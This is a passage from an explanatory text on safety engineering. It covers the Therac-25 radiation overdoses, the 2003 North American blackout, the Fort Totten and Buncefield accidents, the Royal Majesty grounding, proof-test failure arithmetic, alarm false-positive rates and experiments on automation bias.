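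| 11 April 1986, Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died after three weeks |
| 17 January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; already had terminal cancer |

The doses are uncertain because different clinics got very different results when they simulated the faults. On Leveson and Turner's evidence, the overdoses caused or contributed to the deaths of three patients, the two at Tyler and the second at Yakima. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015) reports four deaths, perhaps because it includes the woman in Hamilton, whose autopsy gave cancer as the cause of death.

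### What "Malfunction 54" told the operator

The first Tyler patient was due to receive 180 rads of electrons on his upper back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, moved the cursor up, changed it to "e", and pressed return to keep the other entries, which were correct. The screen showed "verified" and "beam ready". She pressed "B" to turn on the beam, and the machine soon stopped with the message "Malfunction 54".

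The hospital's only explanation of the message was a sheet on the side of the machine, which described it as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low, two errors that call for opposite responses. Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, adds that AECL had expected only its own developers to see such messages.

The rest of the screen pointed to the harmless meaning. It showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units of radiation the operator had requested, and it showed a "treatment pause", the less serious of two kinds of shutdown. After a "suspend", operators had to reset the whole machine, but after a pause they could continue by pressing "P", up to five times. Pauses were routine. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the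 overdoses had been told in training that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible.

The operator pressed "P". The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second dose hit him. She could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the treatment-room door.

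The machine measured the dose with ion chambers, which detected the electric charge that radiation releases as it passes through them. The concentrated beam released more charge than the chambers could handle, so they became saturated and gave a low reading. As a result, the machine reported the overdose as an underdose.

When the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, later reproduced the fault, his own ion chamber also saturated, and it read about 804 rads. It was the same kind of instrument as the first, so it was a poor check until he allowed for its limits. He noticed the saturation, extended the chamber's range, and found that the dose was over 4,000 rads.

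### Eight seconds at Tyler

Three weeks after the first accident at Tyler, the same operator made the same correction and a second patient received an overdose. This time the intercom worked, and she heard the patient moaning. Hager took the machine out of service. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and the two of them worked together to reproduce the fault. Hager had to practice typing fast enough, because the fault appeared only when somebody edited the entries quickly.

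AECL then traced the fault, which depended on several tasks running at the same time:

1. The operator typed "x" and moved the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The software marked the data entry as complete.
2. One routine looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about eight seconds.
3. The routine should have checked for edits throughout this time. It checked only while a certain flag was on, and the software cleared the flag after the first of several delays.
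4. The operator went back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line within the eight seconds. The screen showed the correction, but the routine missed it.
5. Another task did read the correction, and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The first routine finished, found the data entry marked as complete, and let the treatment proceed with the beam settings for X-rays.

The patient received a narrow beam at far too high a current. The software appears to have had no check that compared the turntable's position with the beam settings. The fault was a *race condition*, in which the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first. Skilled operators were more likely to trigger it than novices. AECL changed the software to keep the flag on until it had set all the magnets, and to record whether the cursor was still on the command line.

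A watchdog timer would not have helped, since every task was running on schedule.

### A counter that returned to zero

The second Yakima patient was due to receive 86 rads in all, including 7 for two X-ray films. After the films, the operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment. He then gave the "set" command, which should have returned the turntable to the treatment position. The console showed "beam ready", and he turned on the beam.

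While the software waited for an operator to finish setting up, it ran a test routine several hundred times, and each run added one to a counter. Another task checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The programmer evidently intended zero to mean that no check was needed. But the counter was stored in a single byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so every 256th run returned it to zero.

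The operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments. The software skipped the check and turned on the full beam with the mirror in its path. The console showed no dose, because the field-light position had no ion chamber. The machine paused after five or six seconds, and he pressed "P".

If operators give the command at random moments, about one attempt in 256 will occur when the variable is zero. A tester who made 100 attempts would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. The repair set the variable to a fixed non-zero value on every run instead of adding one.

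### What AECL told the hospitals

After the first overdose, the physicist in Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could deliver electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers replied that it could not. The patient sued in the autumn of 1985, but the company still did not investigate.

At Hamilton, the machine had shut down five times while displaying "no dose", and the operator had pressed "P" after each of the first four. AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected that one of the switches on the turntable had failed briefly, so it redesigned the switch system to tolerate one bad switch. It then told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude" (100,000 times), although it admitted in its final report on the accident that it could only suspect the cause. Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably a software error, and an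 official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) suspected the counter that was later blamed for the Yakima accident.

A consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent sensor for the turntable, and Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November 1985. AECL did not fit one, but the clinic fitted one to its own machine, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. The regulator also wanted dose-rate malfunctions to suspend treatment, but AECL only cut the number of times an operator could press "P" from five to three.

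The first Yakima patient developed a striped burn a few months after her machine received the new switch system. Staff X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL wrote that the Therac-25 could not have caused the damage and that there had apparently been no similar cases. The switch system was an unconfirmed fix, but the hospital's physicist later explained that its claimed improvement of five orders of magnitude was one reason staff had not suspected the machine.

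After the first overdose at Tyler, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. Hager recalled them telling him that AECL knew of no overdoses. They suggested an electrical fault, but an independent firm found no sign of one. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, four days before the second overdose.

AECL first responded to the fault Hager had found by telling hospitals to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger. In June 1986, AECL proposed more thorough changes, including a separate hardware shutdown, but it had not installed them when the second Yakima patient received his overdose seven months later. In February 1987, the FDA and the Canadian authorities had AECL recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment.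 AECL issued its final plan in July.

### Stopping after one pulse

The Therac-25 delivered its beam in short pulses. The original software cut the high voltage only after three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver the Tyler overdoses. Under the new plan, a separate circuit compared every pulse with a fixed threshold. After a single high pulse, it blocked the signal that triggered the next one, and only administrative staff could reset the circuit.

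Correcting the software protects patients from faults that somebody has found. The circuit responds to an excessive pulse whatever its cause, so it also covers faults that nobody has found, provided they produce a pulse the sensor can detect. The engineers had to know what a dangerous beam looked like, but they didn't have to list all the ways the software could produce one. An FDA official argued for this approach in February 1987, when he wrote that his agency could not find every way the software might fail.

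The circuit limits an overdose but does not prevent it, because the first pulse has already reached the patient. If a 25,000-rad overdose consisted of 50 equal pulses, the circuit would reduce it to 500 rads, which is still more than twice a typical treatment dose.

The shutdown circuit also had its own logic and its own means of stopping the beam, but it used the machine's existing ion chambers as its sensors. A saturated chamber could still give a signal above the threshold, but there was no chamber in the field-light position, so the circuit alone might have missed the second Yakima overdose. AECL's quality assurance manager said the full set of changes planned after Tyler would have prevented that accident. The final plan added a sensor that showed the operator the turntable's position directly, and the machine would not turn on the beam in the field-light position or between positions.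 Halifax had already fitted a fixed ion chamber, and Yakima was installing one.

The strongest evidence for keeping hardware interlocks comes from the older Therac-20. At a training centre in Chicago, its fuses and circuit breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students started using the machine, then gave no trouble for months. After hearing about the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, found that the students' unusual ways of editing had triggered the same software error, and that the protective circuits had kept the beam off each time. No patient is known to have suffered an overdose from this error on a Therac-20.

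Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in *The Therac-25* (2017) that engineers still often replaced hardware interlocks with software, and that software often controlled the interlocks that remained.

### False trips and bypasses

The Chicago fuses also illustrate a drawback of separate stops. People who see a stop trip repeatedly without finding a cause tend to blame the stop. The fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired the machine, and they were only a nuisance until Borger investigated.

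Suppose a device trips falsely in one treatment in 1,000, while a real overdose would occur in one in 100,000. A clinic that treats 40 patients a day will have a false trip about once every 25 working days, and only about one trip in 101 will be real. An operator who restarts the machine without investigating will therefore nearly always do no harm. Designers can reduce false trips with better sensors or two-of-three voting, but the restart procedure should also require checks that would expose a real fault, such as speaking to the patient and measuring the dose with a different instrument.

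The "P" key was a bypass that AECL had built into the machine. Elsewhere, people tape down door switches or run a wire around a relay that keeps tripping. Some bypasses are legitimate, because technicians may need to run a machine with its door open. A bypass is safer if it requires a key that the operator does not hold, keeps a light on while the protection is off, and restores the protection after a set time. Without the light, the next shift may rely on a stop that has been disabled. Leveson found newer systems in which operators could turn off alarms without leaving any indication. Her general rule is that it should be easy to put a system into a safe state and hard to take it out of one.

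### When stopping is dangerous

A false trip on a radiotherapy machine usually just causes a delay. Stopping a train is normally safe, but not in a burning tunnel, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. A protective device in an aircraft therefore has to remove one harmful function and leave the rest working, or hand control to a system that can keep flying the aircraft. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, a presentation on US Air Force-funded research, describes an extension of Simplex with several recovery actions instead of one. The monitor then has to select among them, which makes it more complicated and harder to verify.

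A device that can take over an aircraft may cause a crash if it acts when it should not, as MCAS did on a false reading. Suppose a device would prevent a crash on one flight in 10 million. If it trips falsely on one flight in 10,000, and one false trip in 1,000 leads to a crash, it will also cause a crash on one flight in 10 million, so the aircraft would be no safer with it.

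## Finding out that the monitoring itself has failed

People notice a protective device that trips when it shouldn't, but they can easily miss that a device can no longer trip, because it is as silent as a working one when there is nothing to signal.

Designers can remove some of the ambiguity by having the system send a continuous signal while conditions are safe. Suppose a current flows through the petrol tank's high-level float switch while the level is low, and the alarm sounds when the current stops. A high level opens the switch and stops the current. A broken wire or a power cut also stops the current, so these faults cause a false alarm, which somebody will investigate. A float that has rusted in the low position still goes undetected, because the current keeps flowing.

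### Alive signals, timestamps and tests

Engineers call the regular pulse from a working device an *alive signal*, or heartbeat. Something outside the device has to watch for it, since an alarm program that has stopped cannot raise an alarm about its own failure. The signal should come from the function operators rely on, because a computer can still send a signal every second while its alarm program is stuck.

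If each reading carries the time it was measured, the screen can grey out old values, such as those more than ten seconds old. The sensor has to add the timestamp, because a computer that adds it on display will put a new time on an old reading. On the Cambrian Coast line, true timestamps could have shown the signallers that their green flags dated from before the restart. Timestamps, like alive signals, cannot reveal a jammed float, because the gauge takes a new reading of the same wrong level every second. Comparing the level with the flow can reveal this fault. The Competent Authority notes that later versions of Buncefield's gauging system could raise an alarm if the level reading did not fit the filling data.

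In a *self-test*, a device checks its own memory, circuits and power supply, perhaps many times an hour. Self-tests are easy to run, but they mostly cover electronics. The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* cites a figure of under 10% for the share of hazardous malfunctions that arise in the processing hardware. The rest arise in sensors and in the valves and motors that carry out commands. Software also has to keep a record of what a self-test found. Charette (2009), in *Automated to Death*, describes a Boeing 777 that was allowed to keep flying after one of the six accelerometers in its motion-sensing unit failed in 2001. When a second failed in 2005, a hidden software error let the unit use data from the first failed accelerometer again, and the aircraft pitched up and climbed by itself. The crew landed safely.

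An *injected fault* tests more of the chain. Every night, a device could send a false "tank full" signal from the float's terminals and check that the alarm reaches the control room. This tests the cable, the computer and the alarm program, but not the float. People must be able to tell the test from a real alarm, as the American missile warning centre learned in 1979, and a real alarm must still get through during the test.

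A proof test can check the whole system if the tester raises the float itself and watches the valve shut. But it only shows that the system worked during the test, and the switch can fail later the same day.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It began in Ohio on the network of FirstEnergy, whose operators relied on alarms because nobody could watch every line and voltage at once. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The alarm program had apparently stalled while processing that alarm or a later one, and incoming data built up until it overflowed the program's buffer.

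| Time | Network and computers | What reached the operators |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Alarm program stalls | Nothing |
| 14:27 | Line A touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | A call from AEP, a neighbouring utility, at 14:32 |
| 14:41 | Main server fails and its programs move to the backup | Nothing |
| 14:54 | Backup server fails | Slow screens and frozen charts |
| 15:05 | Line B touches a tree and disconnects | Nothing |
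| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but alarms stay frozen | Nothing |
| 15:32 | Line C touches a tree and disconnects | Calls from power plants and other control centres |
| 15:41 | Line A disconnects for good | Another call from AEP at 15:45 |
| 16:05 | An overloaded fourth line disconnects, and failures spread | |

The backup server didn't help because the alarm program was still stalled when the backup took it over. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Both servers had automatically paged the computer staff. After the restart, diagnostic software confirmed that every expected process was running, so the staff believed they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the control room whether alarms were coming in, which one test alarm would have shown.

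While the servers were down, some paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, and their pens drew straight lines at the last valid values. Nobody is known to have commented on the straight lines.

The rest of the system was still collecting accurate data, and FirstEnergy was sending the data to its neighbours, who could see trouble that its own operators could not. When AEP first called, about Line A, the FirstEnergy operator had seen nothing at his end. Some colleagues discussed the call uneasily at 14:51, then let it drop. When AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its equipment, a FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarms, so he saw no problem. AEP then decided to treat some of the evidence as a "fluke".

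The Perry nuclear plant called three times about disturbances, the last time to warn that its reactor unit was close to disconnecting. A tree-trimming crew saw a line hit a tree and reported it, but named the wrong line. The operator could see power still flowing in that line, so the report seemed false. Even at 15:56, FirstEnergy thought the trouble was elsewhere and that AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

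These callers were providing independent checks. The operators judged the calls by the absence of alarms, but they should have used the calls to check whether the alarms were working. This would have taken about a minute, because their displays could still show whether a line's circuit breakers were open. At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm, an operator told the computer staff that "nothing seems to be updating". The operators first compared a caller's report with their displays after AEP's call at 15:45.

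Discovering the failure earlier might have limited the damage. The Task Force found through modelling that if FirstEnergy had deliberately cut off 500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41, the fourth line would have stayed connected, although Line A might have failed anyway. FirstEnergy's system had no alarm to warn operators that the alarm program had stopped working, even though the program had failed before in other ways.

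NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's reliability council, objects to citing "the alarm processor failed" or a tree as a cause. It looks for causes in decisions that people and organisations could have made differently. On that view, running a control room on alarms with no way to detect their loss was a cause, and the stalled program exposed it.

Nobody has a list of the people who died because of the blackout. Anderson and Bell (2012), in *Lights out*, estimated the number for New York City with a statistical model that allowed for weather and season. They found about 90 more deaths than expected, with accidental deaths up by 122% and deaths from disease up by 25%. The figure for accidental deaths is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% to 287%. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* repeats some possible reasons, including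 stopped lifts, closed pharmacies and slower ambulances. An official count can miss such deaths. After the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, Spain confirmed seven deaths, but *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* estimated about 160 more.

### Fort Totten: a false "clear"

Railways have long used signals that fail towards safety. In a *track circuit*, a transmitter sends an electric current along the rails to a receiver. A train's wheels connect the two rails and divert the current, so the receiver gets none and treats the track as occupied. If the transmitter fails or a wire breaks, the receiver also gets no current, and approaching trains have to stop.

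On the Washington Metro, one of these circuits failed the other way. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) records that train 112 ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station at about 16:58 on 22 June 2009. Charette explains that a spurious signal from the transmitter had reached the receiver by a path outside the rails. The train's wheels could not interrupt this signal and the receiver accepted it as valid, so the circuit was in effect producing its own alive signal while a train stood on it.

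The same fault had stopped the train in front. Once the control system no longer detected that train, it stopped sending it speed commands, and the train did not have enough momentum to roll into the next circuit, where the system would have detected it again. The operator of train 112 saw the stopped train and braked, from a speed that may have been close to 95 km/h. She and eight other people died in the collision.

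The control centre's computer raised alarms about faulty track circuits, but they were useless as a warning because they were so frequent and gave operators so little to distinguish a train the system had stopped detecting from a harmless glitch.

Metro had seen this failure before, when a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect stopped trains. Archived data later showed that the circuit had been faulty since at least 1988. Metro improved its circuit test and issued bulletins requiring technicians to use the new version. After the Fort Totten crash, none of the technicians investigators interviewed was familiar with it. RT&S's *NTSB cites track circuit failure and WMATA's lack of safety culture* reports the NTSB's conclusion that the test would have exposed the faulty circuit before the accident. Metro had no effective way of checking whether technicians were performing the test.

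### How often to test

A short calculation shows what a proof test is worth. Let λ be the rate of undetected dangerous failures and T the interval between tests. If λT is small, it is roughly the probability that the device fails during one interval. The failure is equally likely at any moment in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. The device is therefore dead for a fraction λT × ½ of the time, and if the process needs it at a random moment, the chance of finding it dead is

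average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

Suppose the tank's high-level switch has 2 failures per million hours that only a test would reveal. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests the average probability that the switch is not working is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0088, or about 0.9%. Testing every ten years raises it to about 9%, and testing monthly lowers it to 0.07%.

If the tank would overflow once in five years with only the gauge, testing the switch every year would reduce that to about once in 570 years, and testing it every ten years would reduce it to about once in 60. The risk varies between tests, from close to zero just after one to about twice the average just before the next.

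The failure rate is hard to know. At two failures per million hours, a switch fails about once in 57 years, so a depot with one switch may never see a failure, while a depot with 20 would expect one about every three years. Proof tests are the best place to look for these failures, provided that staff record every failed test before they repair the switch.

### When the formula breaks down

The formula overstates the risk when the interval is long. For tests every ten years at this rate, the exact result is 8.3%. For an interval of 57 years, the formula gives 50% and the exact result is 37%. These errors are at least cautious, whereas most of the others understate the risk.

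- *The test misses some faults.* Suppose a yearly test reveals 80% of them and the rest stay until the company replaces the switch after 20 years. The first group contributes 0.7% and the second 3.5%, so the total is 4.2%, nearly five times the 0.9% that the formula promised.
- *The device ages.* The derivation assumes a constant failure rate. Rust and wear make failures more likely with time, and a rate measured on new switches will be too low for old ones.
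- *The device is out of service.* A switch that waits three months for a replacement while the tank stays in use adds 25 percentage points to that year's figure.
- *Two devices share a test date.* If two switches each have a 0.9% chance of being dead, multiplying the figures gives 77 in a million. But both are most likely to be dead just before the test, and the correct average, (λT)²/3, is about 102 in a million. Failures common to both, which the beta factor covers, usually add more than that.
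- *The test itself disables the device.* Suppose that after one test in 50 the technician leaves the switch disconnected. It will then be dead for the whole of the next interval, which adds 2% whatever the interval is. Going from yearly to monthly tests would cut the original 0.9% to 0.07% and leave the 2% untouched.

If a misunderstanding makes the technician repeat that mistake every time, the extra term can approach 100%.

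### Buncefield: a switch disabled by its test lever

The switch on Tank 912, the last protection against the overflow at Buncefield, failed. According to the Competent Authority, a weight hung from the switch inside the tank. If the petrol rose too far, the floating lid would lift the weight, which would raise a magnet. The magnet would operate an electrical contact to sound the alarm and close the valves on the incoming pipelines.

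A lever on the outside allowed staff to test the switch without filling the tank, and it had three positions:

- Horizontal was the normal position, in which a rising lid could operate the switch.
- Raising the lever lifted the magnet and set off the alarm, so this was the test.
- Lowering it was the test for tanks where the switch guarded against too *little* fuel. On Tank 912 this position disabled the switch, because the magnet could no longer rise far enough.

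A padlock was supposed to hold the switch's test lever horizontal, because the lever could otherwise drop under its own weight. An earlier model had a slot that helped keep the lever in place, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had simplified the design. TAV's instructions told users to refit the padlock after a test but did not explain that the switch needed it to work. Motherwell Control Systems, the contractor that installed the switch in July 2004, apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off.

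The test sheet called for monthly alarm tests, though the records of them were poor. Typically, someone raised the lever, heard the alarm and correctly recorded that the contact and alarm worked. When the tester let go of the lever, the tank lost its protection until the next test, unless the lever happened to stay level. Frequent testing did not help, because it checked the switch only while someone was holding the lever up. The test also bypassed the weight and the floating lid, so it would not have detected a sunken lid.

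A failure mode and effects analysis at TAV would probably have caught this with a single row for "padlock missing". A final line on the test sheet requiring a second person to check the lever's position would probably have caught it too.

The switch mattered more than usual because the gauge was unreliable. It had stuck 14 times between 31 August and 11 December 2005, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising the gauge to the top of its travel and letting it settle again. At other times they called Motherwell, whose engineers got it moving without finding out why it had stuck. Each repair removed the symptom that would have prompted an investigation. Supervisors recorded only some of these episodes as faults, and the operations manager did not know how often they happened.

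One supervisor had asked for a backup high-level switch because he distrusted the gauge. Management never considered the weaknesses in the gauge and the switches together, although the depot had run tanks without the switches before. An earlier switch on Tank 912 was known to be out of order by the first week of April 2004, but the tank stayed in use and nobody fitted a new switch until 1 July. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank, had gone at least nine months without one.

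After the explosion, TAV fitted a pin that prevents the lever from falling below the horizontal.

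## Warning operators and relying on them to notice

A working alarm still needs somebody to act on it, and people's response depends largely on how often it has been wrong. Suppose danger occurs once in 10,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of dangers and sounds falsely in 1% of safe checks. In a million checks:

- Dangers: 100, of which the alarm catches 99
- Safe checks: 999,900, of which 1%, or 9,999, set off the alarm
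- Real alarms as a share of all alarms: 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999), or about 1%

The alarm is accurate, but nearly all checks are made in safe conditions, so a small error rate on those checks produces far more false alarms than real ones. If the system checks once a minute, the operator hears about 14 false alarms a day and one real alarm a week.

Silence is much more reliable. On the same figures, danger is present in only about one silent check in 990,000, so an operator who trusts silence is nearly always right while the alarm works. If the alarm has stopped working, the chance of danger during silence rises back to one in 10,000.

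In 1995 James Bliss and two colleagues published an experiment in which students heard alarms that were real 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real. This is a poor rule when the stakes are high. If 1% of alarms are real, someone who answers one in 100, without knowing which is real, will miss 99% of the dangers the alarm detected. At that rate, a check is worth making if the harm it could prevent is more than about 100 times as great as the burden of checking. A two-minute walk to a petrol tank is easily worthwhile by that standard, but few people will make it 14 times a day for months.

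False alarms can also keep people alert. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of failure-detection research, describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 39 maritime students diagnosed disturbances, some of them false. The false alarms made the students check the automated systems more often. The students also took longer to solve the problems, partly because they handled them one at a time.

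### What designers can change

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often the alarm errs and what fraction of its checks involve danger. Designers can change both, as in these options for the same million checks.

| Design | Dangers caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Stricter threshold (catches 90%, false in 0.1%) | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
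| Alarm active only in the riskiest tenth of checks | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Two sensors must agree | 98 | 100 | 50% |

The stricter threshold misses ten dangers instead of one, which may outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms. Limiting the alarm to risky periods, such as deliveries to the tank, works only if the designers identified those periods correctly. Requiring two sensors to agree gives the best result, provided their errors are independent.

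Designers can also combine alarms that share a cause and show how urgent each one is. Otherwise, there may be too many alarms for them to be useful, as happened with the track-circuit alarms before the Fort Totten accident.

An alarm should also keep sounding for as long as the danger lasts. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. According to the BEA's final report, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the warning started again. He could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

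### Royal Majesty: 34 hours off course

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The next evening it ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traced the error to the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver, which came loose about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's compass and speed. The estimate did not allow for wind and current, which carried the ship sideways at an average of about half a knot.

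The receiver chirped for one second, then showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about 3 inches high, in the chart room behind the main console. It also had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected an alarm. All the watch officers knew what the letters meant. They testified that they had not seen the letters, although they read coordinates from the receiver every hour to plot the ship's position.

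The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot ignored the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without satellite data to send blank fields or a position that stopped changing. Raytheon, which made the receiver, expected the autopilot to read the mark. The NTSB thought a failure modes and effects analysis of the whole bridge system would probably have exposed the mismatch.

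The officers had several apparent checks on the ship's position:

| Check | What it showed | Why it did not reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | Ship on its planned track | The officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver |
| Map on the radar screen | Ship on its planned track | The map used the same receiver |
| Position alarm | Silence | It compared the receiver's estimate with the autopilot's own, and both used the same compass and speed data |
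| First buoy of the traffic lane | A radar target at the expected time and place | The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck |
| Depth alarm | Silence | Somebody had left it at 0 metres, the harbour setting |
| Master's questions about the buoys | The officers said the ship had passed both | One officer had not confirmed his buoy by eye, and another had not seen his at all |

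On earlier voyages, poor satellite reception had made the GPS position jump about, which usually set off the position alarm. The officers came to rely on the alarm and stopped watching for "SOL" and "DR". Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry had described this habit in 1980 as a "primary/backup inversion", in which people treat a backup warning as their main source of information. On this voyage, the estimated position moved smoothly, so it did not set off the alarm.

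Loran-C, a navigation system based on radio stations on land, offered an independent check. The second officer regarded it as a backup in case the GPS failed, so he did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found their positions about a mile apart. If the ship had drifted steadily, the positions should have differed by about 14 miles at 17:00. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

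During the last two hours, lookouts reported a yellow light, several high red lights and then blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them. He told the master he had seen the second buoy, and later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". His radar was set to a range of six miles, but a 12-mile range would have shown Nantucket. A depth alarm at its usual setting of 3 metres might have sounded 40 minutes before the grounding.

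STN Atlas had warned in its manual that navigators could lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and had proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development. The NTSB recommended that STN Atlas build in multiple independent receivers, comparison of their positions, and alerts to the crew. It also recommended that critical alarms keep sounding until somebody silenced them.

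### Watching or controlling

Experiments from the late 1970s gave conflicting results on whether people notice failures better when they control a system or when they watch it. At the University of Illinois, Kessel and Wickens had people follow a moving target on a screen with a joystick, or watch an autopilot do so. Participants had to press a trigger when the system began to respond differently to commands. Gawron reports that people who were controlling the system detected the changes faster and more accurately. Removing the joystick's resistance did not make detection worse, although Kessel and Wickens had suspected that the people in control felt the change through the joystick.

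Ephrath and Curry got the opposite result with 15 professional pilots in a landing simulator with no outside visibility. The pilots flew the approach by hand, left it to the autopilot, or controlled one axis while the autopilot controlled the other. They detected failures faster on an axis the autopilot was flying than on one they were flying by hand, and they never missed a failure on the autopilot's axis.

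The engineer William Rouse suggested in 1981 that controlling a system helps people notice a failure if it gives them cues to the failure and the workload leaves them enough attention to use those cues. His explanation fits both experiments, since following a target takes less effort than landing blind in gusts. It also suggests that the quiet watches on the *Royal Majesty* were closer to the Illinois task, because the officers had attention to spare but the automation left them little to do that would have revealed the drift.

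Whether pilots notice a failure, and how quickly, also depends on the kind of failure. In a 1968 simulator experiment that Gawron describes, Vreuls and colleagues made the autopilot either stop controlling or steer slowly off course. Pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which it stopped controlling, but only 5 of 216 in which it drifted. A caution light reduced the number they missed. In a later experiment with 24 pilots, Beringer and Harris found that pilots responded to a sudden roll within 5 seconds but took between 13 seconds and over 4 minutes to respond to a slowly drifting attitude indicator. An engineer who measures reaction times with obvious failures will therefore underestimate how long pilots take to notice a less obvious one.

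### Reliable automation and missed failures

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested whether an automated system's steady reliability makes people worse at monitoring it. Forty people without pilot training used a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions, and they had to deal with any malfunction it missed.

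For some participants, the system caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block, either 14 or nine. For others, it alternated between the two. Participants detected about a third of the malfunctions the system missed when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when it varied. They did well in every condition when watching the gauges was their only task, so lack of ability does not explain the misses. People with other tasks to do apparently shifted their attention away from the system when its reliability stayed constant.

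Gawron summarises results from a 1996 chapter by Parasuraman and colleagues. People detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engine themselves, and under 40% when they supervised an automated monitor. Pilots supervising the automated monitor detected under 60%. In another experiment, people detected fewer automation failures as the automation became more reliable.

The psychologist Neville Moray objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. If a gauge rarely goes wrong, it is sensible to check it only occasionally, and someone who does this will still miss a fault that appears briefly between two checks. To show complacency, experimenters need to compare how often people looked with how often they should have. His objection affects how much to blame the person monitoring, but designers should still expect people to miss the same number of failures.

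Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had eighty students fly a simple simulated mission, half of them with a computer that monitored the gauges and recommended actions. They told the students that the gauges were always right but the computer was sometimes wrong. When the computer failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When it recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

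*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can happen. In weak automation bias, people follow the system without looking at evidence that is easy to check. In strong automation bias, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. Error rates alone do not show which kind occurred. A student who never looked at the gauges needs a reason to look, while one who looked and disregarded them needs a reason to trust them. The paper bases this distinction on existing experiments, which it did not repeat.

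### What the simulators leave out

Laboratory tests may well overestimate how often professionals notice a failure, even though professionals have advantages over a student with an hour's practice and nothing at stake. Professionals know their equipment better, can ask colleagues and may die if they are wrong, which should all help. But people who have just seen a failure expect another. In the 1993 experiment even the more reliable system missed a malfunction every five minutes on average, while the *Royal Majesty*'s officers had used their GPS for three and a half years with no trouble they considered serious.

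In a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published in 1998, every professional pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although none of the other indicators showed a fire. Afterwards, about two-thirds of them remembered at least one supporting sign that had not been there. The task was familiar to them, but an unnecessary shutdown in a simulator has no real consequences.

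Simulators are good for finding out which designs make people miss more failures, but much less useful for predicting how many a particular crew will miss. The 59% figure is therefore not suitable for use in a safety calculation for a ship or a control room.

### Two crashes with hands-free driving

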